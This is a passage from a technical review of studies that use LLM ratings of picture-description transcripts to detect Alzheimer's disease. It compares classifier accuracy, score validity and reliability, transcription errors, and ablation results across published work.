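The classifiers using Claude's and GPT-4o's scores identified the same number of patients and differed only by two false alarms. Results from the two smaller models' scores are hard to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gave healthy speakers an average of 1.87 for saliency of information and impaired speakers 2.08. A score that is close to 2 for almost everyone does little to help a classifier separate the two groups, which may explain the poor results.

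With automatic transcripts, accuracy was 84% for Claude, 78% for GPT-4o, 64% for GPT-4o-mini and 51% for LLaMA. Claude's accuracy dropped only from 85% to 84%, but the two figures don't seem to cover the same speakers. The published rates for automatic transcripts fit a test set of 45 speakers, 22 of them patients, rather than 48. If the three missing speakers were the ones whose recordings the software couldn't transcribe, the comparison makes automatic transcription look better than it is.

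### Which scores the classifier used

SHAP ranked saliency of information and semantic categories highest in the best-performing models. Causal and temporal relations and mental state language contributed least in almost every case.

Mental state language ranked low because Claude often gave healthy speakers a 2 for not mentioning thoughts and feelings, which the standard instruction doesn't cover. That left little room for patients to score worse. For causal and temporal relations, the pathologists who reviewed Claude's output thought it sometimes missed severe problems. Both low ranks may therefore reflect how Claude scored these constructs rather than how well patients preserve the abilities.

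A score can also rank low because it overlaps with another score. The general cognition score separates the two groups about as widely as saliency does, but it wasn't among the scores the best models relied on most. When two scores are correlated, a set of decision trees can use one and make little use of the other.

### A milder group of patients

Xu and colleagues also used a second set of recordings, from Wisconsin. The impaired speakers in it averaged 25.8 on the MMSE, compared with 19.7 in the Pitt corpus, and their milder impairment is closer to what a screening programme would aim to detect. Privacy rules prevented the use of commercial LLMs on these recordings, so Xu and colleagues used only LLaMA to score them. With manual transcripts, none of its seven scores reliably separated impaired from unimpaired speakers.

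The researchers tried two ways of transferring Claude's skill to a model they could run locally. Training LLaMA on Claude's output didn't help. Training a logistic regression to predict Claude's scores from the embeddings of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, worked better, but only two of the seven predicted scores reliably separated the groups. Claude never scored the Wisconsin speakers, so its accuracy on this milder group is unknown.

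### Five scores from GPT-4

Heitz, Schneider and Langer (2024), in *Linguistic Features Extracted by GPT-4 Improve Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, tested what LLM scores add to conventional measures. They first asked GPT-4 to list five signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech, without showing it any transcripts. It listed word-finding difficulties, semantic paraphasias (saying a related but wrong word, such as "oven" for "sink"), simplified syntax, impoverished vocabulary and impaired discourse. GPT-4 then rated each ADReSS transcript from 1 to 7 on each sign.

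The researchers cut out the examiner's words, because prompts such as "Is there anything else?" are more common in patients' recordings. They also used the original Pitt audio for automatic transcription, because they found that the noise removal in ADReSS had deleted so much speech that several files contained little or no intelligible voice.

The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the 156 speakers into ten groups and classifying the speakers in each group with a forest trained on the other nine. They compared the five GPT-4 scores with 40 established measures, such as average word length and the ratio of pronouns to nouns. The table lists the AUC for each set of inputs.

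| Inputs | Manual transcripts | Google transcripts | Whisper transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4 scores | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| 40 established measures | 0.885 | 0.893 | 0.874 |
| All 45 | 0.931 | 0.900 | 0.886 |

Adding the scores raised the AUC by a statistically significant 0.046 on manual transcripts. On automatic transcripts, which any practical screening tool would have to use, the gains were 0.007 and 0.012, and neither was significant.

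The five scores performed worst when used alone, but they took five of the top six places in the combined model's SHAP ranking. These results are compatible because the scores seem to add information missing from the word counts, which capture details that an LLM handles badly. Heitz and colleagues give the example of average word length, one of their most useful measures, which an LLM would struggle to estimate because it is poor at counting letters.

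The forest may also have failed to use some of the information in the scores. Patients averaged 3.2 for impoverished vocabulary and healthy speakers 2.1, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.5. If the scores followed a bell curve in each group, ranking people by this score alone would give an AUC of roughly 0.85, above the 0.767 that the forest reached with all five scores. A simpler classifier might therefore have performed better with the same scores.

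### Scores compared with the model's own verdict

An LLM can also judge directly whether a speaker has dementia, without the scores. Heitz and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do this without any training examples. Its AUC on manual transcripts was 0.827, higher than the forest achieved with its five scores. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and on Google's transcripts GPT-4 did slightly worse than the forest (0.750 against 0.760). These results don't suggest that splitting the judgement into named parts made it more accurate.

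In *Macro-descriptors for Alzheimer's disease detection using large language models*, Botelho, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) had LLMs annotate transcripts for high-level properties such as coherence and lexical diversity, then trained a classifier on these descriptors. It reached up to 81% accuracy and did better than asking the LLM directly for a diagnosis. The comparison favours the descriptors in one respect, because their classifier learns from labelled patients and an LLM answering directly may not.

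In *Devising a Set of Compact and Explainable Spoken Language Feature*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to produce reference material, not to judge patients. They divided the Cookie Theft picture into three parts, had GPT-4o list keywords for each part 50 times, and checked the lists by hand. GPT-4o also wrote 15 descriptions of the whole picture as a healthy older person might give them. Ordinary software then counted how many keywords each speaker mentioned and measured how closely the speaker's wording matched the 15 descriptions.

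Some further measures, such as the number of filled pauses, brought the total to 15 features. A random forest using them classified 41 of the 48 ADReSS test speakers correctly (85.4%), compared with 75.0% for 40 traditional linguistic features. Xu and colleagues also got 41 right with Claude's scores. Much of the diagnostic information in these transcripts evidently lies in what people mention, which a program can count without an LLM having to rate the speaker. The counts are also easier to verify than a severity score, since anyone can check whether the word "stool" appears.

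### What language models treat as signs of dementia

An LLM's scores may partly reflect its overall impression of a speaker. Peled-Cohen and colleagues studied what creates that impression, using 514 Cookie Theft descriptions from the Pitt corpus. They asked 27 lay people and three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to judge intuitively whether each speaker was healthy or had dementia. Ten of the lay people read each description, and the study used their majority judgment.

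The researchers had designed their 38 yes-or-no questions with a neurologist and a neuropsychologist. After GPT-4o had answered the questions for every text, they fitted separate logistic regressions to the clinical diagnoses, the LLMs' majority verdicts and the lay majority verdicts. They measured fit with McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − ln(L) ÷ ln(L₀)

L is the probability the fitted model assigns to all the observed labels together, and L₀ is the same probability for a model that uses only how common each label is. The value was 0.209 for the diagnoses, 0.527 for the LLMs' verdicts and 0.058 for the lay verdicts. For the diagnoses, this means the typical probability given to the correct label rose from about 0.50 with the frequency-only model to 0.58 with the fitted one. The researchers fitted these regressions to all 514 texts, so the values measure fit, not accuracy on new speakers.

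The 38 answers thus account for the LLMs' judgments much better than they account for the diagnoses. Circularity may explain part of the difference, because GPT-4o both answered the questions and cast one of the three votes. But the difference is also a reason for caution about scores-only detectors, since features that sound clinical can match an LLM's judgments about dementia more closely than they match dementia itself.

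Lay people relied on few consistent cues: vague language, sentence length, and whether the speaker mentioned the girl and the mother. They took short sentences as a sign of health, although short sentences were associated with a dementia diagnosis. The LLMs used many more cues, including rich vocabulary, remarks about the characters' thoughts, and the speaker's mood, but they identified only 60% of the 283 descriptions from people with a diagnosis, compared with 57% for lay people. Missed cases made up 70% of the LLMs' errors.

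Peled-Cohen and colleagues looked for a pattern in 88 texts where the LLM majority disagreed with both the lay majority and the diagnosis. The LLMs had answered "healthy" whenever a text lacked signs such as hesitation, repeated ideas, grammatical errors or disfluencies. Those answers were all wrong, so each of these fluent speakers was a patient the LLMs had missed. The texts are few and were chosen because the LLMs had failed on them, so they don't show how often the LLMs miss fluent patients overall.

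Such mistakes could happen when a patient speaks fluently but leaves out much of the picture. Suppose a patient says, "It's a kitchen. There's a mother and her two children, and it looks like a nice day outside." The sentences contain no error to quote, but they omit the cookies, the tipping stool and the flooded floor. An LLM that looks for visible errors will miss this patient, who may be the sort of early case that screening is meant to find.

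A good set of constructs could partly correct this habit by making the LLM check for omissions. Xu and colleagues' saliency score does this, which may be one reason their classifier relied on it. Their detector still missed five patients and raised only two false alarms, although the simple baseline by Luz and colleagues, which used no LLM, missed nine patients.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

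Cui and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance and readability: the best speech detectors are opaque, and those that write readable rationales are less accurate. Xu and colleagues also concede that earlier detectors built on BERT outperform theirs. The next table compares readable and opaque detectors. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for patients and healthy speakers.

| Detector | What the classifier receives | Test data | Result |
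|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Seven Claude scores | 48 ADReSS test speakers | 85% accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | 15 readable features | 48 ADReSS test speakers | 85% accuracy |
| *Beyond surface form* | Transcript, processed by BERT | 48 ADReSS test speakers | Macro-F1 of 0.80 |
| Heitz and colleagues | Five GPT-4 scores and 40 readable measures | 156 ADReSS speakers, cross-validated | AUC of 0.93 |
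| Heitz and colleagues | Transcript, processed by a retrained GPT-4o | 156 ADReSS speakers, cross-validated | AUC of 0.89 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Embeddings of transcript and description | 71 ADReSSo test speakers | 91% accuracy |
| Cui and colleagues | Audio | ADReSS and ADReSSo combined | 89% accuracy |

The highest accuracies belong to opaque detectors, but they come from different test sets. Hsu and colleagues report a sensitivity of 91.08%, which matches the share of all verdicts that were correct over three runs (194 of 213). Together with their specificity of 96.29% (104 of 108), that overall accuracy implies that 90 of the 105 verdicts on patients were correct, a sensitivity of about 86%.

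Cui and colleagues' comparison provides little evidence about interpretability. Their audio model reached 89.3% on the combined data, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with a few examples, reached 63.7%. Only the audio model was trained on labelled recordings, which could explain the gap whether or not either model wrote a rationale.

Heitz and colleagues made the fairest comparison, using the same speakers and the same ten-fold procedure throughout. Their 40 readable measures matched the retrained GPT-4o almost exactly (0.885 against 0.886), and adding the five scores to those measures made the readable model better than GPT-4o. The five scores alone did much worse. Lima and colleagues' 100 readable features did only slightly worse than embeddings in validation. These results suggest that readable inputs can compete with opaque ones if there are enough of them, and that performance suffers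 mainly when a transcript is reduced to a handful of scores.

The ADReSS test set is too small to settle the matter. When two detectors judge the same people, the standard test (McNemar's exact test) uses only the people whom exactly one of them classified correctly. If there are five such people and the same detector is right about all of them, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. With six, it is 3%. One detector must classify at least six more people correctly than the other, a difference of 12.5 percentage points, to pass the usual 5% threshold. To be significantly better than Xu and colleagues' detector, another detector would have to classify at least 47 of the 48 speakers correctly.

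Larger tests may still favour opaque models. *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?* (2026) reports that retrained versions of the language models BERT and T5 set a new record on the full Pitt corpus. But a model that leads on one archive may not lead on another. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) found that audio detectors trained on the cleaned-up ADReSS and ADReSSo recordings often did better on recordings from the same archive but worse on a separate set of 56 Cookie Theft recordings. The best result on the separate set, a macro-F1 of 0.74, came from training on the unprocessed Pitt audio. A scores-only detector that works from transcripts might lose less performance on new recordings, but Xu and colleagues didn't test their best one that way.

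Some detectors are only partly interpretable. In *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models*, Xiao, Christensen and Goetze (2025) compare how well two versions of the LLM Mistral-7B predict a transcript, one adapted to patients' speech and the other to healthy speech. They measure this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A lower perplexity from the patient version than from the healthy version counts as evidence of dementia. The method beat the top entry in the 2020 ADReSS challenge by 6.35%. Xiao and colleagues call its decision boundary interpretable, and it is easy to plot, but a clinician cannot tell from the two perplexities which words or omissions produced them.

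### Old scoring models and missing replications

The LLMs in these experiments are far behind today's. Xu and colleagues published in June 2026 but used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 and GPT-4o from August 2024, the best models they could afford when they ran the experiment. The large gap between those two and the smaller models suggests that a more capable LLM could produce more informative scores.

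Newer models don't always do better. When Heitz and colleagues asked the models for a direct diagnosis, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.677, compared with 0.827 for the older GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4's scores with GPT-4o's also lowered the combined model's AUC slightly, from 0.931 to 0.910. Each new model therefore needs its own test, and a detector that depends on a commercial LLM may need retesting whenever the company changes the model.

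No one appears to have published a rerun of Xu and colleagues' experiment with a 2026 model. The closest recent work is *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (2026), in which LLM agents extract readable evidence from a person's performance on several cognitive tasks and a classifier receives only that evidence. Those tasks include delayed recall of a word list, which tests memory directly, so good results there wouldn't show how much information an LLM's scores can capture from a picture description.

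The most informative replication would use the Wisconsin recordings, where the patients are less impaired and LLaMA's scores failed. Since those recordings can't be sent to a commercial service, the replication would need a strong model that runs on the researchers' own computers. A fully local version of Hsu and colleagues' detector, using Llama 3 8B, had an F1 of 81.6%, compared with 91.1% for the GPT-4 version. Llama 3 8B is small and now old, so the gap may be smaller with current local models.

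## Validation studies of whether the scores measure what they name

Even without leakage, a score can help a classifier without measuring its construct if it tracks some other difference between the groups. In the Pitt recordings that Xu and colleagues used, the impaired speakers were on average about seven years older than the healthy ones and had 1.7 fewer years of schooling. A score labelled "structural language" that tracked only schooling would still partly separate the two groups. Xu and colleagues corrected for age, gender and education before comparing the groups, but groups can also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

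Researchers test the construct validity of a word-finding score by checking that it agrees more with other measures of word-finding and with expert judgment than with measures of other abilities. The score should also have test-retest reliability, meaning that the same person gets a similar score on another occasion. Studies of either property often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Reliability alone doesn't show that a score measures word-finding, since a score that measured schooling instead would also be very repeatable.

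### Word-finding difficulty and human raters

Heitz and colleagues made the most direct check, comparing GPT-4's word-finding score, one of its five scores, with a rough substitute they called the disfluency ratio. This ratio is the number of fillers, broken-off words, repetitions, revisions and pauses that human transcribers had marked, divided by the number of words. The word-finding score had a correlation of 0.63 with the ratio and at most 0.55 with any of the 40 established measures. A valid score would correlate most strongly with the ratio, but the gap is small, and people also hesitate when they are nervous or planning a sentence.

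A psychologist and a speech therapist rated word-finding difficulty in all 156 speakers, using both the recordings and the transcripts. The intraclass correlation was 0.55 between the two specialists (95% interval 0.43 to 0.65) and 0.53 between GPT-4 and the specialists (0.44 to 0.62). GPT-4 therefore agreed with the specialists about as well as they agreed with each other, although GPT-4 had only the transcripts. Because the specialists agreed only modestly, their ratings are an uncertain standard.

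Some of this agreement comes from mixing patients with healthy speakers. GPT-4's word-finding scores differed between the groups by 1.34 standard deviations. If the specialists' ratings differed by as much, the group difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.31, even with no agreement within either group. The observed correlation of 0.53 is clearly higher, so GPT-4's scores probably reflected more than the difference between the groups. A correlation for patients alone would be stronger evidence.

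GPT-4 also scored consistently. Rewording the prompt changed its scores by an average of 0.25 points on the seven-point scale, and changing the random seed changed them by 0.18. But these tests used the same transcripts each time, so they don't show whether a speaker would get the same score on another day. Consistent scores can also be inaccurate. Sunkavalli found that averaging an LLM's repeated marks for essays made the marks more stable but not more accurate. No humans checked the other four GPT-4 scores.

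Peled-Cohen and colleagues made a similar check on their 38 yes-or-no questions. Three people answered them for ten descriptions, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.557, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a statistical test designed to compare models with human annotators, GPT-4o had a 90% chance of answering at least as well as a human annotator, compared with 83% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 70% for Llama. Ten descriptions is a small sample, and it is easier to judge whether a speaker mentioned the boy than how severe a problem is.

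### What Claude's seven scores correlate with

Xu and colleagues had no human ratings of their seven constructs. They measured how far apart the groups' scores were, how the scores related to the MMSE, and how consistent the scores were between visits. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with manual transcripts. Hedges' g is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. The table leaves out the minus signs.

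| Construct | Group difference (Hedges' g) | Correlation with MMSE | ICC between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency of information | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Semantic categories | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Referential cohesion | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Causal and temporal relations | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Mental state language | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Structural language and speech | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
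| General cognition and perception | 1.04 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

By the usual convention, a difference of 0.8 or more is large, and five of the seven constructs exceed that threshold. The correlations with the MMSE are good evidence that the scores track the severity of cognitive impairment. They are much weaker evidence that each score measures the construct it is named for, because the MMSE tests general cognitive ability and doesn't measure how clearly someone uses pronouns. Five of the seven correlations fall between 0.61 and 0.65, so the MMSE barely distinguishes among those scores. Validating the referential cohesion score would require a more direct measure, such as a count of the pronouns that listeners could not resolve.

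The severity labels also depend on which LLM assigns them. GPT-4o gave healthy speakers an average of 1.79 for causal and temporal relations, slightly higher than the 1.75 that Claude gave impaired speakers. Both models' scores separated healthy from impaired speakers, but the same score meant something different depending on the model.

Such differences can have a large effect on decisions. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open LLMs with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 automated raters, which scored 189 interviews for depression. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in total scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. On average, two randomly chosen raters, each with an AUC of at least 0.70, disagreed on the screening decision for 40% of the people.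 Resetting the cut-offs using 40 people with known questionnaire results halved that figure. A dementia detector might also need new cut-offs after a change of LLM, although this study used depression interviews rather than picture descriptions.

### Milder impairment in Wisconsin

The results were much weaker for the milder Wisconsin group, where LLaMA was the only LLM that Xu and colleagues could use. With manual transcripts, the seven group differences in LLaMA's scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.20 standard deviations. The scores' correlations with the MMSE were no larger than 0.16.

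The regression that imitated Claude's scores did better, with group differences of 0.19 to 0.55. Its scores correlated with the MMSE at 0.18 to 0.27 and with a word-list learning and memory test at 0.14 to 0.24. The ICCs ranged from 0.06 to 0.47, so some of the scores were barely repeatable.

The most informative construct also changed with the type of transcript. With manual transcripts, referential cohesion separated the groups best, at 0.55. With automatic transcripts of the same speakers, it fell to 0.16, while general cognition rose from 0.37 to 0.70. The study had only 49 impaired speakers, so chance may account for some of the change. But if a small change in the input can alter which ability appears impaired, an explanation shouldn't rely heavily on the construct's name.

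### What one score says about one patient

An ICC between 0.41 and 0.55 means that roughly half the variation in a score reflects lasting differences between people. Xu and colleagues point out that Claude's scores varied less within a person than between the groups, so variation within a person is unlikely to explain the group differences. It is a bigger problem for a clinician interpreting a single patient's score.

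Take saliency of information, the most repeatable score. The published averages and effect size imply a standard deviation of about one point on the scale from 0 to 3. The typical error in a single score is then

standard deviation × √(1 − ICC) = 1 × √0.45 ≈ 0.67

When someone is tested twice, both scores contain error, so the difference must exceed 1.96 × √2 × 0.67, or about 1.9 points, to be distinguished from ordinary variation at the 95% level. Scores are whole numbers, so only a change of at least two points would count, and a patient who moves one point from "mild" to "moderate" has not clearly changed. A single score of 3 also probably overstates the problem. Because the average across all speakers is about 1.2, the best estimate of that person's lasting level is about 2.2.

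This calculation may be too pessimistic because the Pitt visits were about a year apart. Some patients will have declined in that time, which lowers the ICC even if the score is accurate. Two recordings made in the same week would separate measurement error from decline.

Combining several scores would reduce error if their errors were independent, but it would help much less if one impression of the speaker raises or lowers all seven together.

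### Separate measurements or one impression

A clinician who sees six raised scores may take them as six separate findings. Correlations among the scores would help show how many separate findings they represent, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Heitz and colleagues report them. The correlation matrix that Heitz and colleagues publish compares GPT-4's scores only with the established measures.

Some overlap between the scores seems to be built into the prompt, which defines word-finding difficulty partly as the use of words like "thing", and impoverished vocabulary partly as reliance on general terms. Saying "thing" for "stool" can therefore worsen both scores. In one published example, GPT-4 raised a patient's score for semantic paraphasias because of a more general difficulty. It gave a 2, on a scale where 1 means "not at all", and explained that there was "no clear evidence of semantic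 paraphasias, but some difficulty in expression".

Xu and colleagues' reviewers similarly reported that Claude sometimes judged a construct by evidence that belonged to another. Their complaint about words such as "outta" applied to four of the seven scores, so one habit of speech could look like four deficits.

Claude's average scores for healthy speakers ranged from 0.37 for referential cohesion to 1.48 for mental state language, so it was not simply giving all seven features the same score. Dementia also damages several abilities together, so even perfect measurements would be correlated. A high correlation between two scores could therefore come from the disease or from the rater.

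Research on depression ratings shows that scores can be consistent without being accurate. Lin's 880 automated raters scored eight symptoms of depression, and their scores were highly consistent across symptoms, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91. But a rater's alpha was unrelated to how well it identified depression (a correlation of 0.02), even though researchers often treat a high alpha as a sign of quality. Lin notes that a model can base all its symptom scores on one overall impression, whether that impression is right or wrong.

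A rating of a specific quality can be less informative about that quality than an overall rating. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by second-language writers, one rater's overall marks correlated with the reference scores for logicality at 0.76, while the same rater's logicality marks correlated at only 0.72. The pattern was the same for complexity and willingness.

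One remedy is to remove what the scores have in common and examine what remains. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) does this for learners' speech. A measure built only from fluency features correlated with all ten human ratings at 0.68 to 0.77, including ratings of content. After the researchers removed overall proficiency, the measure still correlated with ratings of fluency and related qualities, but no longer with ratings of content. Researchers could test a dementia score the same way, using the MMSE or the average of the other scores in place of proficiency.

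A more direct test is to change one property of a transcript and compare all the scores before and after. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the general design, in which an LLM rates one attribute of something with and without a good or bad remark about an unrelated attribute. For the Cookie Theft picture, a researcher could delete the sentence about the overflowing sink, which should worsen the saliency score but not change the grammar score. Changing every "going to" to "gonna" should not affect the saliency score. The LLM rewriting in *Beyond surface form*, which turns a transcript into a summary or a list of scenes, could supply a third version that keeps most of the content but replaces the wording.

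Such tests can also show that a score is unaffected by something it should measure. In the study of learners' speech, changing how a transcript represents pauses did not change LLMs' fluency scores. If that also holds for patients, a description that mentions "long pauses" may come with a fluency score that those pauses did not affect.

### Scoring answers that can be right or wrong

*Agentic Cognitive Profiling* avoids much of this difficulty by using tasks with correct answers. Six of its eight tasks come from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a standard screening test, and include naming pictures, repeating digits and subtracting sevens. The other two ask people to recall a 16-word list after 10 and 30 minutes. An LLM interprets each answer, ordinary code does the counting, and a second LLM checks the result against the transcript.

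The researchers tested the system on 68 of 402 older Cantonese speakers. Its scores on the MoCA tasks exactly matched the manual scores 90.5% of the time, weighted by the points each task is worth. For the ten-minute word recall, they matched 94.1% of the time, but this fell to 27.9% when the LLM did the counting, with an average error of more than two words.

The second LLM, which served as a checker, mattered most where scoring required judgment. In a task where people say what two things have in common, removing the checker lowered the match from 82.3% to 64.7%. The researchers had noticed that the first LLM sometimes invented evidence to justify a wrong score, especially when it was a small model. Even with the checker, the system accepted "both can move" as the similarity between a train and a bicycle, an answer the human assessor had rejected as too general.

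This is a stronger case for construct validity than any of the picture-description studies make, but much of it relies on evidence from earlier research that the tests' scoring rules measure memory or attention. Matching a clinician's score shows only that the system applies those rules correctly. The approach carries over only partly to picture descriptions, because a program can check whether someone mentioned the sink, but there is no set of correct answers for judging coherence.

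### What transcription errors do to a description

Most of these scores depend on a transcript, and automatic transcription is less accurate for patients than for healthy speakers. Word error rate divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number actually spoken. Heitz and colleagues measured a median rate of 43% for patients and 31% for healthy speakers with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and 40% and 30% with Google's. In German recordings, *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) reports that all three systems tested made more errors for people with mild cognitive impairment than for healthy speakers, and the most for people with dementia. Speaking style is one likely reason, as *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that people with dementia gave voice commands more slowly and quietly.

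Some transcription errors hide symptoms of dementia. Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025) found in *WhisperD* that four standard Whisper models kept only 4% to 7% of the "uh"s and "um"s in test recordings of people with dementia. Whisper also tends to produce fluent sentences, so it may lose false starts and self-corrections. In the invented example at the start of this report, "up on the, uh, the thing" could become "up on the thing", which removes the hesitation before the missing word. Training on patients' speech raised the share of fillers kept by the medium-sized model from 4% to 70% and cut its word error rate from 39% to 24%.

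Pauses disappear from plain text too, but software can restore them from each word's start and end times. Xu and colleagues used these times to mark short, medium and long pauses in their automatic transcripts. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) describes a similar method for German clinical interviews that writes out the length of each pause in seconds.

Other transcription errors make healthy speech look impaired. Automatic transcription raised Claude's average severity score for healthy speakers on all seven constructs, with the largest rise in general cognition, from 0.94 to 1.28. Automatic transcription also lowered the ICC for six of the seven. Garbled words can look like poor word choice, and *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* reports inconsistent punctuation as another problem. This affects any judgment about grammar, because the software's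 punctuation determines where a speaker's sentences end.

The most troubling transcription errors are sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) describe running 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from controls. In one case, it added "That's my daughter" to a speaker's retelling of a story about a cat in a tree. An LLM could reasonably describe that speaker as losing the thread and quote the sentence as evidence, even though it isn't in the recording.

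Inventions were more common in recordings with a larger share of silence or background noise. Long pauses are also typical of dementia, so patients with dementia may face a similar risk, although the study did not include them. At a rate of about 1% per recording, a picture description split into a dozen such recordings would have roughly an 11% chance of containing at least one invention.

The problem has since shrunk but not disappeared. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 affected recordings in December 2023, after an update to Whisper, it still invented text for 12 of them. They found no inventions when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents a version of Whisper built to transcribe every word as spoken. It produced no harmful inventions on the affected recordings but got stuck repeating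 itself on ten, which the developers fixed by deleting words with implausibly short durations. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a later version of standard Whisper, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech.

### Dialect, schooling and second languages

Transcription can also change how a speaker's dialect is scored. Claude treated "hafta" as a sign of impairment, but Akinrintoyo and colleagues replaced it with "have to" in the transcripts they used to train their system. The same patient could therefore get a better structural-language score with one transcriber than with another. Dialect can also lead speech recognition software to invent sentences. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), four of 16 transcribed conversations contained sentences that were not in the audio. Whisper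 added a line about a beloved wife to one woman's account of her mother's death.

The scores are also harder to interpret for people speaking a second language, because examiners grade learners on many of the qualities that dementia scores count as symptoms. The ten ratings in the study of learners' speech included fluency, complexity and logicality. An LLM cannot determine from a transcript alone whether simple grammar reflects a disease or a language learned late in life.

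Non-native speakers' hesitations are also difficult to transcribe. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) found that Whisper kept 2.5% of these speakers' filler words by default and 40.8% when prompted to include them. But prompting also made Whisper invent text, including a sentence about a briefcase that it repeated. In a dementia assessment, that repetition would look like one of the better-established signs of the disease.

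Clinical tests normally account for schooling by comparing each person with healthy people of similar age and education. *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* uses published Hong Kong norms for word recall. No norms existed for its selection of MoCA tasks, so the researchers approximated them by scaling down the norms for the full test. Xu and colleagues' correction for education removes the average effect of schooling from a comparison between groups, but a clinician who reads "2 out of 3" still sees the uncorrected score and can't tell how much of it reflects the patient's schooling.

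Finding out how much these differences matter would require large samples of varied speakers. Koenecke and colleagues found no significant link between a speaker's race and Whisper's hallucinations, but only 27 of their 437 speakers were African American, too few to rule out a link.

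## Experiments that remove the description or use it alone

If a detector bases its verdict on a description, it should perform worse without the description and almost as well with the description alone. Researchers can test both predictions by ablation, which means removing one part of a system or its input and measuring what changes. A detector that receives only an LLM's scores automatically passes both tests because it has no other input. The tests matter for detectors that also have a direct path from the transcript or the sound to the verdict, because the verdict could depend mostly on that path.

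Developers usually retrain the classifier after removing an input, so removing the description tests whether it adds information that the other inputs lack. The result is only indirect evidence of how much the original classifier relied on the description. Suppose a transcript and a description contain the same information, and the classifier gives each half the weight. After retraining without the description, the classifier would give the transcript all the weight and be just as accurate, even though the original classifier used the description.

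### ChatGPT's opinions as an extra input

Bang, Han and Kang (2024) ran an early version of both tests in *Alzheimer's disease recognition from spontaneous speech using large language models*. They transcribed the ADReSSo recordings with Whisper and prompted ChatGPT (GPT-4) to assess how fluently each person had described the picture. It produced a score from 1 to 10 and a paragraph of comments, which the researchers called an opinion. In the training set, the average score was 4.4 for patients and 6.9 for healthy speakers.

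The researchers used BERT to turn the transcripts and opinions into embeddings, then trained a small network on one or both. The counts below were calculated from the published rates for the 71 test speakers.

| Input | Correct verdicts (of 71) | Patients caught (of 35) | Healthy speakers cleared (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 59 | 29 | 30 |
| GPT-4's opinion | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Transcript and GPT-4's opinion | 61 | 27 | 34 |
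| GPT-3.5's opinion | 44 | 12 | 32 |
| GPT-4's opinions, shuffled | 36 | 18 | 18 |

Adding the opinion to the transcript produced only two more correct verdicts. The combined detector cleared four more healthy people but missed two more patients, which is not obviously an improvement for a screening tool. When the classifier also received the audio, it gave 60 correct verdicts with or without the opinion. The best result, 62 correct verdicts, came from a version that processed transcripts and opinions through the same layers of the network.

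Shuffling the opinions reduced accuracy to chance, so the 50 correct verdicts depended on each opinion belonging to the right speaker. Bang and colleagues didn't shuffle the opinions in the combined detector, where it would have helped show whether the two extra correct verdicts came from what the opinions said or just from a change in the network.

### A four-part analysis joined to the transcript

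Hsu and colleagues replaced the single opinion with a structured analysis. They prompt GPT-4 to act as a speech therapist. The prompt describes how readability, fluency, richness of detail and keyword relevance tend to look in patients and in healthy people, and includes one strong and one weak example. GPT-4 scores each feature from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and cites evidence from the transcript for each score.

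The neural network receives the analysis and the transcript as two embeddings of 1,536 numbers each. F1 was 91.5% with both embeddings, 77.4% with the transcript alone and 57.7% with the analysis alone.

The next table gives the same results as counts and adds the results for versions that left out one feature. The published sensitivities again equal the overall accuracy, so the number of correctly classified patients is calculated by subtracting the correctly classified healthy speakers from all correct classifications.

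| Input | Correct verdicts (of 71) | Patients caught (of 35) | Healthy speakers cleared (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and full analysis | 65 | 30 | 35 |
| Transcript alone | 55 | 26 | 29 |
| Analysis alone | 41 | 19 | 22 |
| Both, without readability | 61 | 29 | 32 |
| Both, without fluency | 63 | 31 | 32 |
| Both, without richness of detail | 60 | 29 | 31 |
| Both, without keyword relevance | 56 | 22 | 34 |

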